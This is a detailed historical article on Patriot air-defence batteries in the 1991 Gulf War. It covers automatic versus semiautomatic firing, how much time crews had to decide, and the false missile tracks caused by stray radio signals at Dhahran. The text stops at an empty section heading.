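# Automatic firing, false tracks and missile use by Patriot batteries in the 1991 Gulf War

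## The Patriot battery and the Scud attacks of 1991

Patriot is a mobile US Army air-defence system, designed by the Raytheon Company, in which a ground radar and a computer guide missiles against aircraft and, since the late 1980s, short-range ballistic missiles. During the Gulf War of January and February 1991, American and Israeli crews used it against the missiles that Iraq launched at Saudi Arabia and Israel. This was the first use of a ballistic missile defence in combat (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999, *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*). In the first days, the batteries fired largely under computer control. Some of their missiles went after wreckage or targets that did not exist, and during the war many crews began deciding for themselves when to fire.

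### The battery and its crew

The battery is Patriot's firing unit. The Department of the Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual for Patriot soldiers, lists its main equipment: a radar set, an engagement control station, up to eight launchers, a truck carrying two generators, and a group of antenna masts for the radio links.

The radar sits on a trailer, and nobody works in it while it runs. Its antenna is a phased array of more than 5,000 small radiating elements, which steers its beam electronically without moving. The crew turn the radar only to point it at a different sector. This one radar searches the sky, follows targets and guides the battery's missiles, work that took nine radars in comparable systems, according to the manual. When the radar keeps receiving returns from the same object, the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position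 and speed. Because a track is inferred from radar signals, the computer can hold one for an object that is not there.

The engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a five-ton truck, is the only part of the battery staffed during an air battle. It houses a crew of three and the weapon control computer, which runs the radar, ranks the targets and calculates the guidance. The tactical control officer, normally the leader or assistant leader of one of the battery's platoons, and the tactical control assistant, an enlisted soldier trained to operate and repair the system, each have a radar display. A communications operator looks after the radios. The officer and the assistant monitor the engagements and can intervene in them. They set the system either to an automatic mode, in which the computer selects and fires at targets unless an operator stops it, or to a semiautomatic mode,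 in which an operator must order each engagement. The rest of the battery, which had an authorised strength of about 88 in the Gulf, moved, loaded, supplied and repaired the equipment.

Each launcher holds four missiles in sealed canisters, so a full battery has 32 ready to fire. "Patriot" can mean the whole system or a single missile, so "interceptor" is a clearer name for the missile. The launchers stand apart from the control station, which controls them by radio. After a launch, the radar picks up the interceptor and the computer steers it towards the target. In the last part of the flight, the interceptor also receives radar energy reflected from the target and relays what it picks up to the ground, where the computer calculates corrections. The interceptor does not have to hit the target. According to Sullivan and colleagues, a small radar fuse sets off the warhead close to the target,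 and the explosion drives out 45 kilograms of metal pellets. If the fuse detects no target in the expected interval, the interceptor destroys itself after a set delay. An interceptor fired at empty sky therefore also exploded overhead, and people on the ground could easily mistake the explosion for a hit.

### The battalion's control centre

A Patriot battalion directs up to six batteries from a shelter called the information and coordination central. The shelter looks much like an engagement control station, with two displays, a computer and a crew of three. Its senior operator, the tactical director, is the battalion's counterpart to the tactical control officer. The crew exchange voice and data with every battery, with neighbouring battalions and with the brigade above, and they supervise and control the batteries' fire in an air battle. The battalion's operations staff also prepare the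 tactical data that crews load into the batteries' computers during setup, so the battalion's choices partly determine what those computers do in combat.

*The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to the US Army's history of the war, says that a single battery could find, identify, track and engage a missile without outside help, even from the battalion centre that would normally control it in a battle against aircraft. This independence mattered in the Gulf because of the distances involved. The 11th Air Defense Artillery Brigade, the senior air-defence unit in the theatre, covered an area about 1,000 miles across, and the Patriot radios lacked the range to carry warnings to every battery from the brigade, or in some cases from the battalion. The Army improvised satellite connections to fill the gap. American early-warning satellites could detect the heat of an Iraqi launch and give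 a general direction, but they could not supply a target to shoot at. A battery needed its own radar for that, and the radar could not detect an incoming missile until it was about 100 miles away.

### From aircraft to ballistic missiles

By the time the Army bought Patriot, its designers were concerned mainly with aircraft. An early requirement covered tactical ballistic missiles, which burn their fuel at the start of the flight and then fall along an arc. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger dropped that requirement in 1974 to save money, according to Hildreth and Zinsmeister (1991), in *The Patriot Air Defense System*, a study for the Congressional Research Service. The version that went to Army units in Europe in the mid-1980s could shoot down only aircraft. Work on missile defence then resumed, beginning with a software change called PAC-1, which reached units in 1988. PAC-2, the version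 used against the Iraqi missiles, added a new fuse, heavier warhead fragments and further software changes. The Army had been about to introduce the PAC-2 software when the crisis began, and it produced and installed six successive versions between August 1990 and the end of the war, so crews were learning the system while it was still changing.

The Army had only three PAC-2 interceptors when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and all three were in use for testing at White Sands in New Mexico. Soldiers disconnected them from their instruments and sent them, still stencilled "experimental", to Saudi Arabia with the first battery, which landed at Dhahran and was ready to fire within 48 hours of leaving Texas. The manufacturers moved to round-the-clock production, and five more PAC-2s went straight from the factory to Saudi Arabia in September. By January 1991 there were 480, about three times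 the 158 that crews went on to launch. The figure of 480 comes from an Army briefing cited by Hildreth (1992) in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*.

### Where the batteries stood

The Pentagon's interim report to Congress, *Conduct of the Persian Gulf Conflict* (1991), lists 29 batteries: 21 in Saudi Arabia, six in Israel and two in Turkey. It omits a Dutch battery that defended Jerusalem. If the Army had divided the January stock of PAC-2 missiles evenly among the 29 batteries, each would have had 16 or 17, about half of what its launchers could hold. Many batteries carried a mixture of PAC-1 and PAC-2 missiles.

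Each Patriot battery protected only a small area, 6 to 12 miles across, whose size and shape the crew could program. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American forces, told senators after the war that Patriot was meant to defend a point such as an airfield and had never been designed to defend a whole city. Human Rights Watch's *Means and Methods of Attack and Defense* quotes this testimony in its account of the attacks on Israel. During the war, Patriot nonetheless had to cover places including Riyadh and Tel Aviv.

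Four of the six batteries in Israel had American crews and two had Israeli crews. Israel had insisted on manning its own Patriots, but its operators were still training at Fort Bliss in Texas when the war began. The Israeli air force called them home on 18 January, before they had finished. They arrived two days later with about twenty American maintenance specialists, and more American soldiers joined them. The American colonel who commanded the Patriots sent from Germany had operational control of the Israeli batteries but did not command them. His first two batteries began to land on 19 January and were fully working by the 22nd.

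### The Scud campaign

Most of the missiles Iraq fired were al-Husseins, its own modification of the Soviet Scud-B. Almost everyone in 1991 called them Scuds, and the name has stuck. Iraqi engineers had lengthened the fuel tanks and cut the warhead from about 1,000 kilograms to about 300, which doubled the range to some 600 kilometres. These changes also made the missile less accurate and so unstable that it often broke up as it fell back into thicker air.

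The coalition's air campaign began before dawn on 17 January 1991. Within twenty-four hours, Iraq launched the first of seven Scuds at Israel, which injured twelve people around Tel Aviv, according to *Readying for the Storm*, a chapter of the Army's history. Israel had no working Patriot battery then.

Saudi Arabia came under attack later than many people there believed at the time. The first real missiles, two of them, came down on the Dhahran area at 9:43 p.m. on 20 January, according to the Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm*, a review of wartime logs and reports compiled years later. Yet a battery at Dhahran had already become famous for the first interception in history. *The Patriot Air Defense System* describes that event as an apparent engagement early on the morning of 17 January. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*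 dates it to the 18th and classifies it as a false target. The accounts disagree on the date, but the later review deserves more weight on whether the target was real, because its compilers could compare the battery's report with records of actual Iraqi launches.

The attacks came quickly after 20 January. Shortly after midnight Iraq fired two more Scuds at Dhahran and, within minutes, four at Riyadh. The review lists 19 missiles fired at the eastern Gulf region and, in its chapter on *Scud Incidents in the Riyadh Area*, 18 fired at the capital. Iraq launched 24 of these 37 in the nine days to 28 January. Iraq then fired less often, and aimed some of the February missiles at a new target area around King Khalid Military City in the north. The worst single loss came near the end, on 25 February, when a Scud hit a warehouse near Dhahran that the Army was using as a barracks and killed 28 American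 soldiers. No battery fired at it because one of the two within range was out of service and the other failed to track the missile due to a software problem.

Published Scud totals for the whole campaign range from 81 to 97. Much of the difference arises because the sources counted different things. US Space Command counted 97 launches detected by satellite, including missiles that may have failed soon afterwards. The Department of Defense counted 88 missiles, of which 46 reached the Gulf states and 42 came down in or near Israel. Sullivan and colleagues estimated that about 80 missiles reached these areas.

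Patriot batteries fired at roughly half of the Scuds. Sullivan and colleagues give a total of about 44, with 16 over Israel and 28 over Saudi Arabia, but add that the exact figures remained classified. *Readying for the Storm* reports an Army estimate from March 1991 that 47 Scuds were threatening and Patriots engaged 45 of them, while Hildreth and Zinsmeister write that 47 were engaged and 45 intercepted. One of these is probably a garbled version of the other, and the public record supports only a range of 44 to 47 engaged. Of the Scuds that Patriots did not engage, eleven reached Israel before any battery there was ready, and many others were heading for desert, sea or other undefended areas. A few more were not engaged because batteries had broken down or were undergoing maintenance. At the port of Jubail on 16 February, the only battery was under repair when a Scud fell into the harbour,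 about 500 feet from ammunition stored on a pier.

An engagement is the launch of one or more interceptors at a track, whether or not they succeed. The totals of 44 to 47 count only engagements of real Scuds, so they leave out launches at false tracks.

Analysts still dispute how many Scud warheads the interceptors destroyed. The Army lowered its estimate of the overall success rate from 96 per cent in March 1991 to 59 per cent in April 1992, while the House Committee on Government Operations, in *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, saw a strong case for only 9 per cent. Most of the evidence on what the batteries fired, at what, and on whose decision does not depend on how many warheads they destroyed.

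That evidence still has a large gap. Patriot crews did not routinely run data recorders, apparently because the Army feared they would cause malfunctions. An operator who wanted a record of a track had to press a button for a printout during the engagement, and few did. The Israelis attached recorders to some batteries late in the war and collected a little data. Nobody made comparable recordings in Saudi Arabia, where most of the engagements took place.

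## How Patriot fired in automatic mode and how little time its crew had

Few batteries recorded their engagements, so the fullest public account of how a launch came about is the Army's 1987 field manual for Patriot crews. Chapter 5 divides an engagement into nine events, from searching the sky to judging whether the interceptor worked. The weapon control computer carries out all nine, and the operators can change the result at some of them.

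The manual has one weakness as evidence for 1991. It appeared in February 1987, a year before the first ballistic-missile software reached the units, and it describes its targets as aircraft. The wartime software must have identified falling missiles by rules that the manual does not contain. But the two firing modes and the default in each seem to have stayed the same. Both appear in the chart of the firing process in *Patriot Wars*, by the Army psychologist John Hawley (2017).

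### From radar echo to eligible target

The crew and the battalion shape an automatic engagement mostly before it begins, when they load values into the computer. These values set the sector to search, the places to defend, and the zones and corridors that help distinguish friend from enemy. The computer then carries out the engagement using whatever values are loaded.

The first event is search, in which the computer sweeps the radar beam through the battery's sector. The tactical control assistant can exclude the nearest or farthest ranges or switch to an alternative sector, but these changes can only reduce the normal coverage.

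The second event, track, begins once the radar has found an object. The computer sets how often the radar looks at it again. When the track is stable, the computer reports the object's position to the battalion, whose own computer tries to match it with tracks from other batteries. An operator who distrusts a track can delete it with one switch, although the radar will probably detect the object again if it is still in the search sector. The operator can also call up the A-scope, a display that plots the strength of the returning signal against distance, to recognise jamming or clutter (unwanted echoes that do not come from a target). This is the closest any step comes to checking that the target exists. But the A-scope suits slower battles. If the operator ignores the alert recommending it, the alert returns a minute later, and a Scud takes roughly that long to reach the ground after the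 radar first detects it.

The third event, identification, uses a scoring system. The computer adds points when an aircraft flies along an agreed safe corridor or answers a coded radio challenge, and subtracts points when it enters a prohibited zone or jams the radar. Every few seconds the computer recalculates the total and labels the target a friend, an assumed friend, an unknown or a hostile. The crew can switch between three sets of point values, for peacetime, heightened alert and war. If an operator labels a target "friend" or "hostile", that label overrides the computer's, unless the target correctly answers the most trusted radio challenge, which makes it a "true friend". Entering "unknown" only erases the previous label and lets the computer score the target again.

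Most of this identification process does not help detect a false track, because the scoring assumes that the target is real and only separates friends from enemies. Neither a Scud nor a false track can answer a radio challenge, so the lack of a reply does not distinguish them.

The fourth event, engagement eligibility, combines the label with a standing order called the weapons control status. Under "weapons hold", the computer does not fire automatically at anything. Under "weapons tight", it may fire at targets labelled hostile, and under "weapons free" it may also fire at unknowns. It never fires at targets labelled as friends. The crew set the status for the whole sector with three switches, and the system defaults to "tight" if they select none. Higher headquarters normally decides which status applies.

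Next comes threat assessment. The battery's computer can store up to 16 places to defend, with six active at once, and it gives each a priority from 1 to 8. It does not defend the battery itself unless the crew have entered the battery as one of those places. For each eligible target, the computer works out which of the active places is in danger and how long the crew can still wait:

time to last launch = time for the target to reach the defended place − interceptor flight time

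If a target is 40 seconds from an airfield and an interceptor needs 17 seconds to reach it, the time to last launch is 23 seconds. At zero, an immediate launch would just catch the target at the edge of the defended area. A negative value means the target could reach that edge before the interceptor.

### The to-be-engaged queue

The sixth event, threat prioritisation, produces the to-be-engaged queue, the computer's ranking of the most threatening targets that it may fire at. The operators can call up the queue on their displays, with each target's countdowns beside its number.

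Any target that an operator has ordered the system to engage goes to the top of the queue. The rest are ranked by the priority of the place they threaten. Among targets that threaten places of equal priority, those with less than ten seconds to last launch come first, followed by those an interceptor can reach soonest. Targets with negative times go to the bottom of their group. When the queue is full, a new target gets in only if it outranks the least threatening one already there.

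The computer re-evaluates the queue every second, but the display shows the assistant the order as it stood when he last pressed the switch for engagement data. If the order has since changed, a target number blinks, and he has to press the switch again to see the new order. This would be a small nuisance against aircraft several minutes away, but against several missiles at once, an operator could easily be reading an old list while the computer acted on the current one.

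### Where the two modes part

Up to this point, automatic and semiautomatic mode are the same. They separate in the seventh event, the launch decision.

Every second, the computer predicts where an interceptor would meet each queued target if launched immediately. If that point lies outside the battery's tracking sector, the computer removes the target from the queue. Otherwise, it estimates how long it will be until the target is close enough for a shot with an acceptable chance of success. The display shows this time as a countdown, called the release time.

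In semiautomatic mode, the assistant should press the "engage" switch when the countdown reaches zero, and he can do so until the time to last launch runs out. If he does nothing, the battery does not fire. When the battalion is directing the engagement, its operator first sends an order, an alert appears at the battery, and the assistant acknowledges the alert before pressing the switch.

In automatic mode, the same countdown shows the time left before the computer fires. If the assistant does nothing, the battery launches when the countdown ends. Until then, the crew can prevent the launch or still press "engage" to fire sooner.

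According to the manual, the crew has one guaranteed interval in which to intervene before an automatic launch. This "operator override time" is the minimum period a target must stay on the queue before the computer may fire at it automatically, and the battery or battalion can set it anywhere from 0 to 30 seconds. When nothing else is delaying a launch, a dash appears in front of the release time to show that the system is waiting only for the crew. At a setting of zero, the crew has only the time the target needs to come within range. The main accounts of the war do not give the setting used in 1991, so it is unclear how much of a chance crews had to intervene.

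If Patriot's computer predicts that terrain will hide a target from the radar before the interceptor arrives, it marks the target with an "M" but does not delay an automatic launch. The manual advises the operators to use their own judgement and wait. In automatic mode, they would have to stop the launch to do so.

Weapons assignment, the eighth event, is automatic in both modes. The computer checks once more that nobody has put a hold on the target or changed its label. It selects a launcher, reserves radar time to guide the interceptor, and sends a last radio challenge in case the target is a friendly aircraft. It skips the challenge if the equipment for it is out of order. If the radar is too busy to guide another interceptor, the computer postpones the launch, but never beyond the time to last launch. For example, if a target has eight seconds left and the wait for guidance is ten seconds,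 the computer drops the target from the queue. Otherwise the interceptor launches.

Finally, the computer assesses whether the interceptor destroyed the target. If contact with the interceptor ends at the predicted moment of interception, the computer marks the target as a probable kill. If it has no firm result after a set delay, it records a failure and evaluates the target for another engagement. The assistant can enter a result, but under the manual, he should leave the process alone unless he has definite information.

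### The logic borrowed from Safeguard

Hawley was an air-defence officer in the early 1970s and worked on studies of Patriot from the end of that decade until the Army first fielded it in 1984. He regarded semiautomatic mode as a modest advance on Hawk, Patriot's predecessor, but saw automatic mode as a break with anything the Army's air defenders had used. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the company had adapted automatic mode's engagement logic from Safeguard.

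Safeguard was the first anti-missile system that the United States put into service, briefly, in the 1970s. It was designed to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space in the opening minutes of a nuclear war. Once someone authorized it to begin, its computer ran the battle largely without human involvement. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for Safeguard, because anyone using it would already have accepted enormous risks. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous signals, where a computer was much more likely to mistake one thing for another. He calls Patriot's logic "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual cases.

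The only source for the Safeguard story is a remark by an unnamed engineer, which Hawley reported decades later. The story is plausible, since both systems had to rank and engage fast targets by computer, but the remark does not show how much of Safeguard's logic went into Patriot. Hawley's criticism of the automatic mode does not depend on the story. He objects that the mode was close to all-or-nothing, with few "decision leverage points" at which operators could influence the computer's decision process during an engagement.

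Most of the controls in the manual are settings made in advance or switches that affect the whole sector. Once a track was in the queue, an operator could stop a launch or order an extra one. The sequence in the manual gave him no way to make the computer require better evidence for that track before firing, or temporarily apply a stricter test to one class of signals.

Crews still had only coarse control over automatic firing in the 2003 Iraq war. After a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that the computer could not fire. A battalion officer later ordered the launchers back to ready, apparently only to prepare for a possible shot. The computer had already selected a false missile track as its target, and only the standby setting was preventing a launch.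 The first available launcher fired, and the interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

### Conflicting advice about automatic mode

According to Hawley, Patriot first reached the Army with guidance against using automatic mode. The engineers had included the mode because it was available and because a largely automatic defence might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. His team's studies had supported the view that it was unsuitable against aircraft, but he recalls that some in the Army preferred it.

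The 1987 manual calls automatic the preferred engagement mode, "because of the anticipated intensity of future conflicts", although elsewhere it leaves the choice to each unit's standing procedures. The manual and Hawley's account may both be right about different years. The manual replaced an edition of June 1984, and the Army could have changed its mind in between. The manual is the better evidence of the Army's position shortly before the Gulf War, because it dates from the period and Hawley was writing from memory thirty years later. Crews who went to Saudi Arabia with their systems in automatic mode were at least not defying a settled Army prohibition.

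### Why ballistic missiles seemed to require it

The case for automation grew stronger when Patriot took on defense against ballistic missiles. Despite his doubts about automatic mode, Hawley writes that engaging a ballistic missile required more automated support than semiautomatic mode provided, because the process was too complicated and too quick for a person to take part in directly. He also accepts that many missiles arriving together could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot, or who trusted the computer too little to let it work.

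*High-Tech Missile Hits Bull's-Eye* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) quotes Lieutenant Colonel Lee Neel, who commanded the Patriot battalion at Dhahran, as saying that "there can't be any indecision" in what he called a "Mach-3 world". The article also reports that Patriot cost more and took longer to develop because the Army insisted on a largely automated system that could make split-second decisions.

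This argument conflates two tasks. People are certainly too slow to calculate where an interceptor should meet a falling missile and then steer the interceptor there, but the computer does this in both automatic and semiautomatic mode. Semiautomatic mode only requires a person to press a switch as well, and whether there was time for that can be calculated.

### The seconds available

Suppose that a Scud is flying straight towards the battery at a constant speed. The time left for a decision is then

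T = (R − r)/v − f − p

where R is the distance at which the radar begins to track the Scud, r is its distance from the battery when the interceptor meets it, v is its speed, f is the interceptor's flight time, and p is the time the computer needs to confirm, label and rank the track. The first term is the time the Scud takes to travel from R to r. The crew lose f seconds of that because the interceptor must already be on its way, and p seconds because at first there is nothing for them to judge.

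For R, the website of Frontline's American television documentary *The Gulf War* quotes the naval analyst Norman Friedman, who says that batteries generally detected Scuds at about 70 miles (113 kilometres). He also says that 15 to 18 seconds passed between engagement and the missile's destruction. *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War*, the physicist Theodore Postol's 1992 testimony to Congress, describes a video from Riyadh in which an interceptor climbed almost vertically for about 17 seconds and exploded at a height of roughly 12 kilometres. This flight gives matching values for f and r.

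The sources disagree most about the Scud's speed. Frontline says a Scud could descend at more than 3,000 feet per second, or about 0.9 kilometres per second, which is best read as a minimum. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* (1992) puts the speed at re-entry at 4,000 miles per hour, about 1.8 kilometres per second. The Army's history, in *The Patriot Air Defense System*, gives six times the speed of sound. Postol gives seven to eight times, which would be between 2.1 and 2.4 kilometres per second at the height he describes. The higher values are supported by his photographs, which show the warhead covering about 200 metres in a tenth of a second.

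There is no comparable source for p. The computer described in the manual updated identities every few seconds and the queue every second, so five seconds is a reasonable assumption for a clear track.

If R is 113 kilometres, r is 12 kilometres, v is 1.8 kilometres per second, f is 17 seconds and p is 5 seconds, the Scud takes 56 seconds to reach the meeting point, which leaves 34 seconds for a decision. The table changes one value at a time, except where noted.

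| Change from the central case | Seconds left to decide |
|---|---|
| None | 34 |
| Scud speed 0.9 km/s | 90 |
| Scud speed 2.4 km/s | 20 |
| Tracking begins at 161 km (100 miles) | 61 |
| Tracking begins at 80 km (50 miles) | 16 |
| Interceptor flight time 15 s | 36 |
| Interceptor flight time 18 s | 33 |
| Processing takes 15 s | 24 |
| Interception at 24 km, interceptor flight time 30 s | 14 |
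| Scud speed 2.4 km/s and processing takes 15 s | 10 |

The crew's decision time depends heavily on tracking distance and Scud speed, but hardly at all on the interceptor's flight time within the published range. In the central case, each 10 kilometres of lost tracking distance cuts decision time by nearly six seconds, and the crew has no time to decide if the radar picks up the Scud only 52 kilometres away.

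Hitting the Scud farther out also leaves the crew less time, because the Scud has less distance to travel before interception and the interceptor has more. The table's 30-second flight to 24 kilometres assumes that the interceptor covers the extra distance at about three times the speed of sound, the speed given in the Army's history. Friedman says batteries engaged Scuds at 10 to 20 miles, but he probably means the Scud's distance when the interceptor launched, since he counts the 15 to 18 seconds from that moment. Even so, his figures fit only a slow Scud. At 4,000 miles per hour, a Scud 20 miles away when the interceptor launched would be within two kilometres of the battery 17 seconds later.

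The central case fits the other evidence reasonably well. In Postol's video, the warhead hit the ground about 11 seconds after a second interceptor exploded near it, so the first interceptor had left about half a minute before impact. According to the Army's history, the launch came less than a minute before impact. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, writes that the crew who shot down the Tornado in 2003 had less than ten seconds to decide. The geometry was different in that case because the computer had mistaken the aircraft for a missile that homes on radars, but the crew's decision time shows that the lower end of the table is realistic.

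These figures are upper limits because they measure the time until the last moment at which an interceptor could still reach the chosen meeting point. In automatic mode, the computer could fire earlier, as soon as a shot had an acceptable chance of success and the override time had expired. A cautious crew could not simply have chosen the maximum override time of thirty seconds, because that would have used up nearly all of the central estimate and, against a faster Scud, would have lasted past the final chance to fire.

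Half a minute is enough time for an operator to press a switch, and many crews did so later in the war, after they had taken back the decision to fire. Hawley's claim that ballistic missiles required the automatic mode is therefore too strong for one or two Scuds on a clear radar picture, but it is much more convincing for a mass attack. If four Scuds came into view together and one operator considered them in turn, he would have between eight and nine seconds for each in the central case. A Scud that had broken into pieces could also put several tracks on the screen by itself.

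### What the satellites added

A Scud was in the air for about seven minutes. Early-warning satellites detected the start of the flight, while Patriot's radar detected only the last part. A satellite sent its data to a ground station in the Pacific, which passed them to US Space Command's headquarters at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The headquarters then sent the warning through a communications satellite to the Patriot battalion's control centre.

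How much warning this gave crews is uncertain. One to two minutes is a safer estimate than six or seven, although some warnings may have arrived earlier. *The Patriot Air Defense System* describes a "minute or two" remaining once the warning had reached a battery, and its notes cite a January 1991 magazine headline about a 90-second alert. Air & Space Forces Magazine says that the satellites relayed six minutes' warning, and Friedman puts the time from alert to engagement at six to seven minutes. Those figures look too high, because they cover nearly the missile's whole flight and leave almost no time to detect the launch and pass the message halfway round the world and back.

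The launch warning normally went no further than the battalion's shelter. Some batteries had their own satellite links, and technicians improvised devices, which soldiers called "gizmos", to convert Air Force data into a form that Army equipment could display. A warning could then appear on a screen at a battery. But the Army's history mentions no connection between the satellites and the weapon control computer. So far as the published record shows, the computer had no data on whether a launch had been detected when it determined whether to fire.

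The warning mainly helped the crew get ready. They did not have to keep every radar and launcher on full alert around the clock, and could use the last minute or two to bring the battery up and get to their displays. A battery commander at Dhahran described "organized chaos" to the Los Angeles Times, with dozens of soldiers scrambling into chemical suits while three people in a trailer plotted the incoming missiles. The warning did not give the crew more time to decide, because they had no track to judge until the radar found one.

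A satellite warning could have helped the crew judge whether a track was real. A track that appeared without a warning deserved suspicion, since the satellites detected at least as many launches as the number of missiles analysts later counted. The presence of a warning was much weaker evidence. The Department of Defense found at least 60 false alarms in the theatre's logs, more than the 46 missiles that reached the Gulf states. It attributed most of them to misread heat signals, which on a battlefield can come from bombs, flares or burning ammunition. The crew could not rely fully on the absence of a warning either, because they could not have distinguished a warning that failed somewhere between Colorado and the battery from no launch at all.

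### What a veto was worth

Crews who had such doubts could prevent an automatic launch in several ways. They could switch the battery to semiautomatic mode or set the sector to "weapons hold", but either step would stop all automatic firing, including at any real Scud that arrived with the suspect track. To block fire at only the suspect track, they could place a hold on it or relabel it a friend. Deleting the track worked only until the radar found it again. In an emergency, they could turn off the radar's transmitter, but this erased every track and destroyed any interceptors already in flight. According to Hawley's chart, an operator could still abort an interceptor after launch.

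This list is hard to reconcile with the Department of Defense's review, which states that computers directed the batteries' responses early in the air war and that soldiers "did not have a role in the fire, no-fire decisions". Taken literally, that is probably wrong. Both the manual and Hawley describe automatic mode as one in which a person can intervene, and it would be strange if the wartime software had removed every hold, switch and label that the operators had used before. The review is a general account compiled years later, and it covers the point in one sentence. As a description of practice, the statement is believable. The system did not need the soldiers' agreement, and they did not ordinarily give or withhold it. A battery commander's remark to the Los Angeles Times that "There's not a lot of things that have to occur" also supports this reading.

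According to the review, Patriots did not launch at every false target. Crews may have stopped some launches, or the computer may have classified those tracks as no threat to any defended place. Neither the review's chapter on false targets nor the Army's history describes a crew vetoing an automatic launch.

The operator had little information for deciding, within those 34 seconds, whether to stop a launch. He saw a symbol, a number and a countdown, all of which the computer had derived from the same radar signals that might be causing an error. He could consult the A-scope or ask the battalion whether another battery had the track, but each check took several seconds. Wrongly allowing a launch would lose the Army an interceptor worth between $600,000 and $1 million and cause an explosion over a friendly city, while wrongly stopping one might let a Scud hit the people he was there to protect.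 An operator who was still unsure as the countdown reached zero had good reason not to intervene, and in automatic mode the battery would then fire.

The launch that made Patriot famous took place at Dhahran in the first days of the war. According to the Army's history, the battery fired two interceptors without satellite warning. The missing warning was the best available clue that there was no Scud. To veto the launch on that basis, the crew would have had to trust the Army's newly improvised communications chain more than a computer that was reporting an incoming missile. No one had yet seen either of them work in combat.

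## False tracks from stray radio signals in January 1991

No Scud was over Dhahran that morning, and Iraq's first attack on the Gulf states came more than two days later. The Department of Defense later counted 20 false detections by Patriot batteries in and around Saudi Arabia from 18 to 23 January. Stray radio signals from friendly equipment had entered the radars, and flawed software had turned them into tracks of incoming missiles.

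### The launch at Dhahran on 18 January

Battery A of the 2nd Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery, was guarding the Dhahran airfield. Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Casualties and Damage*, which draws on contemporary newspaper reports, puts the battery's launch at 4:28 a.m. on 18 January. Those reports settle the disagreement over the date. The Army's historians may have confused two nights, because many troops around Dhahran had put on protective suits after a false Scud warning shortly after 4 a.m. on the 17th.

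Two lieutenants and a sergeant were watching the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patriot Defensive Missile Battery Passes First Scud Test in a Flash* (1991). The radar followed what looked like the arc of a falling missile, and the computer automatically ordered the launch. "It was there, we reacted properly and it was gone," Neel, the battalion commander, told reporters. A dozen soldiers nearby cheered.

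People outside believed they had seen the Scud too. In the Los Angeles Times' *Oft-Criticized Patriot Missile Does Its Job*, a soldier on a balcony near the base describes seeing a light that he first took for a plane, and then a Patriot shooting it down. Other witnesses said the Scud was no more than 1,000 feet up when it broke apart. Someone who did not know that the battery had launched two interceptors could have mistaken one of them for the Scud.

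A Saudi military spokesman said the missile had come from Basra in southern Iraq, while the Los Angeles Times reported that it had been launched from Kuwait. Part of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps reported a Scud heading south and three powerful explosions over the air base. It also reported that Iraq had fired three missiles and that one had hit Khobar, where American troops were living. A Fox, an armoured vehicle that tests for chemical weapons, searched the area and found nothing. Another unit recorded in its chronology that a friendly aircraft had caused the explosions by releasing its bombs over an area set aside for unwanted weapons. The two interceptors could have caused two of the three explosions.

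Nothing on the ground contradicted the crew, since a successful interception would also have left the airfield undamaged, and failing to find fragments did not prove that there had been no Scud. The Department of Defense found only one record from the time that correctly described the reported attack as an error. According to the review's Department of Defense endnotes, it was a log kept by the desk for nuclear, biological and chemical incidents at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Most reports described the incident as a false target only after the war, when the discrepancy became public.

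Some later accounts still claimed a first interception. The 11th Air Defense Artillery Brigade's after-action report, *Operation Desert Storm Task Organization* (declassified in 1996), credits Battery A with history's first interception of a tactical ballistic missile. After an advocacy group held an awards ceremony for the twentieth anniversary, the Arms Control Wonk blog post *Missile Defender Day* pointed out that even the Army's own history says only that the engagement "seemed to have occurred". The Army was still commemorating the event in 2016, according to *Fort Sill remembers first Patriot missile intercept* (Crawley, 2016). *Scudbusters of Desert Storm* (Waldrep, 2016) stated that the battery destroyed an Iraqi Scud within seconds.

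### Signals through the back of the radar

According to the GAO's *Patriot Missile Software Problem* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, the radar normally sends out pulses, an object reflects them, and the display shows the object as a plot. A radar calculates the object's distance from the delay between the pulse and its echo, and the direction from where the beam is pointing. Both calculations assume that the signal began as one of the radar's own pulses. If the receiver accepts a signal from another transmitter, the radar calculates a position for an object that does not exist. For example, a stray signal that arrived 0.4 milliseconds after a pulse would look like an echo from 60 kilometres away.

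Patriot was vulnerable to such signals because the back of its radar unit was open. In September 1992 an Army official explained the problem to the trade newspaper Defense Week, whose article is the main source for the Department of Defense on this point. The official named several sources of the signals:

- airborne warning and control aircraft, known as AWACS, which carry a large radar above the fuselage
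- jamming pods, which fighters carry to confuse enemy radars
- test equipment
- airport radars
- communications systems

Patriot batteries could not move away from this equipment because each one protected such a small area that it had to stand close to the airfield or headquarters it was defending. Dhahran had several squadrons flying bombing raids around the clock. The 11th ADA Brigade quotes General Charles Horner, the American air commander, describing the AWACS aircraft on the ground at the Riyadh air base as a possible Scud target. Those aircraft also helped Patriot units identify friendly planes, so switching off their radars would have created another danger.

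For a stray signal to produce a false missile track, the computer had to accept it as an echo, connect it with later signals as though one object were moving, and classify that object as a missile threatening a defended place. The Department of Defense attributes the failure to "software flaws" but does not say which of these steps went wrong, so it is unclear how random interference at Dhahran came to resemble a missile falling along an arc.

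The Los Angeles Times' *Accident Study*, a short item on a study of how electromagnetic radiation affects weapons, gave a different explanation. The study attributed nine accidents in the first week of the war to radiation, including the accidental launch of three Patriots. Research of this kind usually concerns radio energy that directly sets off a weapon's electrical firing circuits, which could launch a missile without a track. At Dhahran, however, the crew watched a track before the computer fired, so the Army's later explanation fits that case better.

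Public evidence that stray radio signals caused the false tracks is still limited, and much of it comes from one official's statement to one newspaper. The 11th ADA Brigade's after-action report lends some support by listing "false/spurious target sources and solutions" among the matters needing more research. Without recordings, nobody can now match a particular false track to its transmitter.

### Twenty false detections in six days

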